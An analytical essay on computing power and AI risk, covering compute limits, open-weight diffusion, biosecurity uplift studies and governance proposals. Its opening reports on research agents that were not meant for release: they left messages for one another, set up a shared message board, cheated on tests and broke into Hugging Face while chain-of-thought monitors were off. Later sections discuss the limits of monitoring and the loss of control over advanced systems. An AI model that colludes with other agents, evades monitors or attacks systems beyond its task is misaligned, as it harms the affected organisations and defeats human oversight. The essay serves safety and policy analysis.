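Lax supervision is another part of the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders connected it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI discovered the July activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

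OpenAI had also left its chain-of-thought monitors off during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Both figures come from the company whose safeguards failed, but they suggest it could have prevented the attack without using fewer chips.

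Even so, the amount of computing power made these mistakes more dangerous. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1 per cent with ten agents and 86 per cent with 20,000. Once one agent has found a way, it can leave a message for the rest, and hundreds of agents can then use a method that each was very unlikely to find alone.

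Something similar happened in July, when one agent started the message board and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, which is the clearest evidence that the number of agents mattered.

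OpenAI says the incident came mainly from agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which takes inference compute. It also says some agents tried riskier strategies as they did more reasoning. A strict limit on each agent's running time might have ended many runs before the attack.

There is less evidence that a bigger model caused the behaviour. The research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the rest. OpenAI's training might have made the research model more inclined to cheat, but we can't tell from those shares without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

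The reports suggest that computing power didn't cause the incident by itself, since working monitors and solvable tasks would probably have prevented it. But with only a dozen short-lived agents, the same mistakes would probably have led to some cheating on a test rather than a break-in lasting several days. Nobody has rerun the test with different numbers of agents, so we can't say how much of the damage was due to how many there were.

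### Does safety work keep up?

Optimists reply that the same chips can be used to supervise AI and make it safer. In 2023, OpenAI expected that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so it planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and run it on "vast amounts of compute".

Part of that plan now works. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Pachocki adds that past advances in alignment have been closely tied to general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models could reason in writing. Halting progress before then would also have halted the development of what became OpenAI's main monitoring tool.

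The study is good evidence that AI can help to fix failures people have already identified, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has noticed, because someone has to define a problem before a machine can measure progress on it. A fix may also teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. Pachocki says that current alignment training can be very effective on average but brittle in unfamiliar situations, and warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

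The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how computing power can help people supervise AI, and where it falls short. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, provided by OpenAI, to have AI agents read them. They say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time without this help. But the agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the researchers to check properly. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

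Automated monitoring can grow with the number of AI agents, since machines can read as fast as other machines write, but human attention can't grow the same way. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in every 1,000. People would have to review 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take about a hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The company could have another AI sort the alarms, but somebody would have to check that AI.

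People also have little time to intervene. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These would react much faster but would depend on the monitor being right.

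It is hard to establish how much computing power goes to this work. Gan's 5 per cent for a racing company is only an assumption. In 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment programme 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount was fixed, so its share of the company's total would have shrunk quickly. A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2023 equals about 2 per cent of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later. OpenAI says it is now putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring, but doesn't say what share.

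More computing power may not help much if the work is limited by something else. Developers can run a hundred times as many tests, but if a model can detect most of them, the extra tests mainly show how it behaves when it detects a test. Developers would need better tests or a way to examine what happens inside the model. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal numbers, and computing power could help with that.

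Developers still rate the risk from their released models as low. They know these models better than anyone else, and no released model has yet caused anything like the disasters critics fear. But developers are judging their own products, and the low ratings cover only the models they release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI was running it without the protections on the models its customers use. A developer's released models can therefore have a good safety record while its research systems pose the most serious risks.

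On the available evidence, safety work is improving but doesn't reliably keep pace. Pachocki, who has strong reason to present OpenAI's progress favourably, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### Could people lose control of an aligned system?

So far the worry has been that an AI system might pursue the wrong aims without anyone noticing. In a post on OpenAI's website on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became far more intelligent than people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They therefore want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as people grow more capable and more confident in safety measures.

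People can lose control of a perfectly aligned AI system, even though it does what they want and never disobeys them. Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid and proposes a major change that no engineer can understand. Its last hundred proposals worked, so the engineers approve this one. They could refuse, but they have no way to judge whether refusing would be better. After some years of this, nobody knows how to run the grid without the system, so although people still have the authority to stop it, they can no longer use that authority sensibly.

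Brockman's comparison with inspecting a contractor's work doesn't help here, because it holds only when people can tell whether a result is good, as a surveyor can by looking for cracks in a house.

A defender of the technology could reply that such a system isn't perfectly aligned. If people want to stay in control, a system that pursues what they want should explain itself, offer them real choices and avoid making them dependent. People can also check work they couldn't do themselves. A mathematician can follow a proof they would never have found. In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, better judges reached better verdicts, and better debaters were no harder to judge.

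This reply is convincing where a system can break its work into steps that people can follow, but some decisions may not allow that. The best explanation a person can understand might leave out the considerations that decided the matter, and choosing what to leave out gives the system a great deal of influence. People also can't confirm that a system is perfectly aligned if they can't understand it, so they would have to trust it on the basis of tests that it may recognise as tests.

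Altman says only that systems vastly beyond our understanding "may" be beyond our control. This is a reasonable argument, but no such system exists to provide evidence for it, and he doesn't specify how large the gap in understanding would have to be. People already depend on companies, markets and power grids that no one person fully understands, but somebody understands each part, and these systems usually change slowly enough for others to learn how they work.

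If Altman and Brockman are right, the optimists' reply is incomplete, because spending computing power on alignment could improve a system's aims and still leave people unable to follow what it does. Some of the computing power would also have to go to helping people understand and judge the system's decisions. OpenAI says in a post that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Those positions are compatible only if OpenAI can tell, while it is still building, how much more capable its systems can become before people can no longer understand them.

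## Who gains power when computing grows?

More computing power could put dangerous abilities in too many hands, or decisive power in too few, and both can happen at once. As an ability gets cheaper, small groups can do what once took a large company or a state. Meanwhile, the biggest computing clusters cost so much that only a few firms and governments can own one.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that cheaper chips and better algorithms usually have at the same time. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead.

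### How many people could do terrible harm?

According to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, Yudkowsky once joked about wider access with his "Moore's Law for Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

Nobody has measured any such minimum, but invented numbers show why even a slow fall would matter. If IQ scores follow the usual bell curve, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people score 160 or more. If the minimum started at 160, it would fall to 145 after 22.5 years, when about 11 million people would meet it, and to 130 after 45 years, when about 180 million would. Suppose each person who met it had a one in 100 million chance each year of trying and succeeding. The annual chance of disaster would rise from 0.25 per cent to 10 per cent and then to 84 per cent, even though people had become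 no more malicious. AI could speed up the fall, because people who lack expertise can use a model's.

The physicist Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that as people understand the world better, they invent more powerful technologies, which give individuals and small groups more ability to improve the world and to damage it. Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway but was no threat to humanity as a whole. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone but lacked the means. Nielsen worries that such a group may one day have a "recipe for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for doing catastrophic damage.

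Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make that happen sooner. He admits this is partly intuition. He points out that the atomic bomb would have seemed impossible to anyone who knew no nuclear physics, since it destroys a city by bringing together two lumps of material that a person could carry.

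The atomic bomb shows that discoveries about nature can be unexpectedly dangerous, but it is also the best counterexample to the idea that knowledge alone spreads destructive power. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because the materials are so hard to make. A recipe for ruin would have to work without such materials.

Alignment wouldn't remove this danger. Nielsen notes that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it obeyed Aum Shinrikyo.

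### The price of a fixed ability

Suppose the compute needed to train a model with some fixed ability falls threefold a year. After five years, training it takes 243 (3⁵) times less compute, so it costs 243 times less even if chips get no cheaper. If chips also deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, as they have recently, the cost falls by another factor of seven. The table shows how the cost of a training run that is $100 million today would fall, including at the slower 1.7-fold rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.

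| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Cost after five years, chip prices unchanged | Cost after five years, chips improving 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $410,000 | $56,000 |
| 1.7-fold | $7 million | $960,000 |

Measured prices have fallen at roughly the faster rate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of a little over threefold a year.

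A small group might not get the full saving, because frontier developers keep their best methods secret. For example, OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A small group working alone would also have to pay for failed attempts.

Using a model that someone else has trained is much easier than training one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said people could use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month and claimed that it surpasses the best humans in some domains. Mowshowitz agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but finds it bad at working out what the user wants. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account, but a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control.

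### How long before anyone can download it?

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

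The lags that Raschka reports have no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These figures leave out the time companies spend testing models before release, so the gap between when an ability first exists and when it is published is longer.

Other estimates are higher. Mozilla's 2026 estimate for Chinese models, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, is as good at skills useful for attacking and defending computers as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks without human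 help is improving quickly. Open-weight models would therefore reach serious abilities soon even if they lagged by half a year.

An AI model can be well behind the leading ones and still be dangerous. Big Technology reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told a conference that a pedestrian doesn't care whether they are hit by a truck at 80 miles per hour or a sports car at 200.

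Someone who downloads a large model may still be unable to run it at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which is more than a dozen H100 chips can hold at about 80 gigabytes each. Most small groups would have to rent such machines, which gives the machines' owner a chance to notice what they are doing. But renting a few machines for a week is far cheaper than training the model.

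### What novices managed in a laboratory

The worst fears about small groups concern biology, where an attacker needs practical skill as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners enough help to do the practical work. The study included 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

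Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody trained them in the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The AI users did somewhat better at growing cells. Of them, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI users also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

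This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes both no help and more than double the success rate, but makes a tenfold effect very unlikely.

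The trial also provides little evidence about the most worrying users. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

AI helps beginners much more with tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's higher figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio. AI gave no advantage on one test, perhaps because everyone already had the key scientific paper. Information is therefore becoming easier to obtain much faster than laboratory skill is, although automated laboratories could change that.

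### What decides between attack and defence?

Defenders can buy the same chips and models as attackers, so wider access doesn't automatically favour attack. In software, it matters a great deal who looks for flaws first. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and its owner uses the newest model to find and repair 90 of them. If an attacker's older model can find only 60 flaws, all among those 90, the attacker will have nothing to exploit. But if the older model has an independent 60 per cent chance of finding each flaw, it will find about six of the remaining ten, and one may be enough for an attack.

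Computing power helps more with finding software flaws than with repairing them and getting the repairs installed. Stamos says that frontier models already find bugs better than any human, and that security teams have more bugs than they can handle. Once a team has written a repair, every user still has to install it. If open-weight models reach an ability seven months after closed ones, a company that updates its systems within a month has plenty of time, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for five months.

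Some damage can't be repaired. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them in ten years, when a better method exists, and no later update will protect the old messages. Governments are therefore already moving to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, which could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on this newer encryption. One describes a quantum attack that weakens the mathematical basis of two standards, while the other three increase confidence in related systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. At the key sizes people use, it is slower than existing methods. The research helped attackers a little in theory, but it helped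 defenders more by giving them an early warning.

Biology is less favourable to defenders. Vaccines are slow to make and deliver, and Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for something harmful that a weaker model helped to design. But attackers also need materials and equipment, so suppliers who check their customers can stop some of them, however much information is available.

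Nielsen argues that danger also depends on the order in which people invent things. A disease may be deadly to one population but harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile defence is more useful if it exists before the missiles. He fears "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would work despite any defence. If one exists, giving defenders more computing power won't help, and the only protection is for nobody to discover it.

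In software, defenders should benefit from more computing power if they get new models before attackers do and install fixes quickly. There is much less reason for optimism where defence is slow and physical.

### Power in few hands

Four companies dominate spending on new data centres. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used up to a fifth of the world's AI compute in late 2025. A single site, Colossus 2, now has capacity equal to about 7.5 per cent of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This concentration gives a few firms a lot of power, though they still compete with one another.

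Brockman said at the Big Technology conference that if models keep improving fast and the leading laboratories stay roughly level, the one with the most compute will win. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, much of it for infrastructure. Brockman's prediction depends largely on assuming that the laboratories stay level, because if they are equal in everything else, only compute can separate them.

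The value of a lead in computing power depends on the contest. The trend that Thompson and colleagues found in chess implies that a program with twice its opponent's computing power should score about 60 per cent of the points. That edge is modest, but Pilz and colleagues note that in trading or a court case the slightly better side may take most of the reward. Military conflict can work the same way. Weather forecasting doesn't, because one agency's better forecast doesn't make another's worse.

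Competition from open-weight models makes a lasting commercial monopoly harder to maintain. If customers can get nearly the same ability a few months later for much less money, the leading company can charge a high price only for its newest models. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects more of the profit to go to firms that build products on top of the models. Brockman replies that the most advanced models will always be the most expensive. Both can be right. Even without a lasting monopoly, a few months of sole access to the newest models might be enough for someone who wants to seize power.

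Governments already use access to chips against one another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result, while chips elsewhere in the region stand idle. The article says China's lag could grow to nine months, which it attributes partly to chip restrictions and partly to American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips.

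Governments also have power over their own companies. In 2026 the US government abruptly shut down Anthropic's Fable model, and about 150 security experts signed a letter criticising the restrictions. Anthropic has since released newer versions, but the episode shows that even a leading laboratory with a lot of compute depends on the state's permission.

A major political worry is that a ruler with enough AI would need fewer people to carry out orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Soldiers can each decide whether to obey, but copies of one AI model have had the same training, so they are likely to obey or refuse together. Whoever controls the training and the chips could gain a loyal workforce without persuading anyone, and more chips would make that workforce bigger.

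Today's models can't replace an army or a civil service, and a would-be dictator would still face other firms and states with computing power of their own. The argument becomes much stronger if one group gets far ahead, or if a government takes control of all the large clusters in its territory. It also matters who chooses a model's aims, because an AI that reliably refuses illegal orders could help protect a constitution, as those Soviet troops did.

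### Who pays?

A data centre can serve customers anywhere, but it takes electricity from a particular grid. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and substations for one site and recovers it from 500,000 households over 30 years. Each household pays $40 a year, before interest. If the data centre's owner pays instead, households avoid that charge, and their bills may fall if the owner also contributes to the cost of the existing grid. But if the site closes after ten years and the owner stops paying, someone else has to cover the remaining $400 million.

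A data center owner that pays for its own power lines can still raise other people's bills, because a large new buyer pushes up the price of electricity when there aren't enough power stations. The effect on bills therefore depends largely on the contract and on how quickly suppliers can add capacity. Residents also have some power, since local opposition has already led developers to cancel projects.

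AI's effect on jobs is harder to measure. Some economists find that young people in occupations exposed to AI are having more trouble getting work, while others blame interest rates and earlier over-hiring. Overall employment has shown little sign of collapse so far. If AI does replace many workers, they will lose bargaining power as well as wages, because strikes work only when employers need the workers.

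### First the leaders, then everyone else

A dangerous ability will usually appear first in a model from one of the biggest spenders. Suppose the training run costs $1 billion, and better algorithms and chips together cut the cost of repeating it 4.5-fold a year. Another large company could repeat it for about $220 million after one year. The cost would fall to about $11 million after three years and little more than $500,000 after five. Meanwhile, the leader would have spent more and reached abilities that nobody else had. If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, small groups will get the ability sooner, perhaps within a few months, judging by the recent record.

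Leading developers may not always be the first to build a dangerous model. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 running at full speed could do that in 28 hours. Someone could therefore train a dangerous specialised model without a large cluster, and rules that apply only to the largest training runs would not cover it.

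A leader that reaches a new capability first can use its head start to prepare defences. Anthropic found its encryption results with unreleased models and shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The delay before small groups catch up protects people from them, but nobody else can check the leader's power during that time. A less scrupulous company could have kept a more serious weakness secret and exploited it.

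One company's restraint also has limits. Pilz and colleagues note that if the leading company finds a model uncontrollable and decides not to use it, falling costs will still let others build something similar later.

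## Would limiting computing power make the world safer?

Most plans for slowing AI involve compute in some way, because governments can control chips more easily than ideas or software. They can't confiscate ideas, and software can cross borders in seconds. Some plans would limit how many chips people have, and others would limit only what companies do with them.

### Why start with chips?

Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to produce. Compute is also easy to count and audit. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) notes that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. A regulator would therefore have few places to watch.

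The chips themselves could enforce the rules. Many phones already block unapproved system software and become useless to a thief, and Aguirre wants similar features in AI chips. A chip could shut down if moved to another country. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or it could do a licensed amount of calculation and then stop until it received new permission, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence.

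*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments are unlikely to sign any AI treaty if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it. To verify a limit on computing power, inspectors would have to check what the declared chips are computing and look for undeclared ones. A site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, but a few hundred chips could be hidden in an ordinary warehouse.

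The UN brief adds that compute is politically contested because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. A country that can't buy the best chips may think a treaty that counts chips is another way to keep it behind.

### Limits on training runs and on chips

Aguirre would cap the total FLOP that anyone can put into a model. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 took, would affect only a handful of companies. But final runs take only a small part of a developer's research compute, so under a cap on each run, developers could still use the rest for experiments that make the next run more effective. They could also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which is one reason to limit how fast models can run, as some of Aguirre's hardware controls would.

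The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed an international agreement that would limit the chips themselves, and so restrict experiments and running copies of AI models as well as training. An H100 running at full capacity for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so someone with a hundred of them would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The drawback is that the limit would also apply to users such as weather agencies and hospitals, so either they would go without or someone would have to decide who deserves an exemption.

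*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on Substack, puts the limit between these two. It proposes capping the total compute an AI company uses for internal research and development, and taxing compute below the cap at a rising rate. The essay argues that token taxes, bans on new data centres and six-month training pauses are unattractive on their own. That seems right about token taxes, which would make AI more expensive for customers but might barely affect a company's experiments. A tax on research compute would at least give the company a reason to drop its least useful experiments first.

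### The AI Futures plan

The most detailed plan for redirecting compute came out on 18 November 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. The two work at the AI Futures Project. Their illustration starts with a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on such research:

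| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder seems to be customer traffic that the company also trains on, which counts towards capabilities.

To produce these figures, the company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the time used, the user and details such as the model and data. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The auditor can check the logs against the number of chips the company has. A company with a million chips has 24 million chip-hours a day, so if its logs account for only 23.5 million, the auditor knows to ask about the missing 500,000, which is equivalent to about 21,000 chips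 running all day.

Deciding which computing jobs fall under the cap is harder than counting them. Larsen and Dean would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Otherwise a company could relabel much of its research as safety work. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful, so a strict auditor would put some of the best alignment work under the cap. Larsen and Dean admit that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nothing outside the cap can improve capabilities much.

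They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. If the example company's compute tripled every year, 15 per cent of it would match the amount originally provided by 64 per cent after about 16 months. The delay is shorter in Gan's model, where a company that cuts its share for development from 50 to 15 per cent needs about 25 months for a sprint that would otherwise take 18.

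Larsen and Dean say a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. They also say that they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

The plan may also increase total computing power, which is a weakness if the goal is to restrain it. In the illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. If customers pay for it, the company can buy more chips, and its allowance for capability research grows with the total. If the total triples every year, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 15 per cent to 5 after one year and to 1.7 after two to keep the compute for that research constant. An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, allows for such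 adjustments, because the government would measure how capable the best models are and change the required allocation to match.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both published proposals that would limit AI progress more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as released models, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Under the last principle, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits and safety measures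 hadn't improved to match.

The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The company could keep using the old model in the meantime, so it would lose less than the full wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the company does in 90 days with the old model what it could have done in 45 with the new one, so it loses 45 days. If the new model makes research only 20 per cent faster, the company loses 15 days.

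The rule therefore has the most effect when each model is a big leap over the last, which is when people most need time to examine it. It also limits how fast AI can improve AI. With a 90-day wait, a chain of models, each built with help from the one before, could have at most about four generations a year.

At present, the waits proposed in the Anthropic CEO's plan would slow companies only a little. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and one new model adds only part of that gain. This supports Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who calls the waits "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

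Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval itself, because nobody can reliably tell which models will be dangerous. They fear companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so his support for such a law would be easy to test.

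### OpenAI's limits on ability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose adjustable limits on superintelligence, each of which a company could cross only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants to measure these limits partly by *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws predict.

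Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for this measure a week earlier. The loss on OpenAI's main set of test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. On the usual scale of natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the right token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

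A cap on prediction error has one clear advantage over a cap on FLOP, because it still blocks better models when someone finds a more efficient training method. A METR employee, speaking for himself, makes this point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The same article contains the best evidence against relying on the measure. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had a similar score. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

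Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, and OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

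The bigger gap is in enforcement. OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan is stronger here because it would give licensed testers the legal power to stop a training run, which companies would find harder to ignore than a rival's disapproval.

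### What the companies did in 2026

Both companies had already slowed some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI said it had stopped product-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

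Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and is moving over a hundred more employees to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future models, compared with the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends for everyone.

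The pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. We can't tell from the pauses how much they slowed AI progress. A company that postpones one training run can use the chips for experiments and learn things that improve the run when it starts.

Rivals and the public mostly had to rely on the companies' own statements about what they had stopped. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But an assessor of safety work can't necessarily account for every chip. OpenAI complains that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. Larsen and Dean's audits would address this problem. Even a company that wanted to keep racing might accept the audits, since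 it would learn what its competitors were doing.

### How quickly would a cap wear out?

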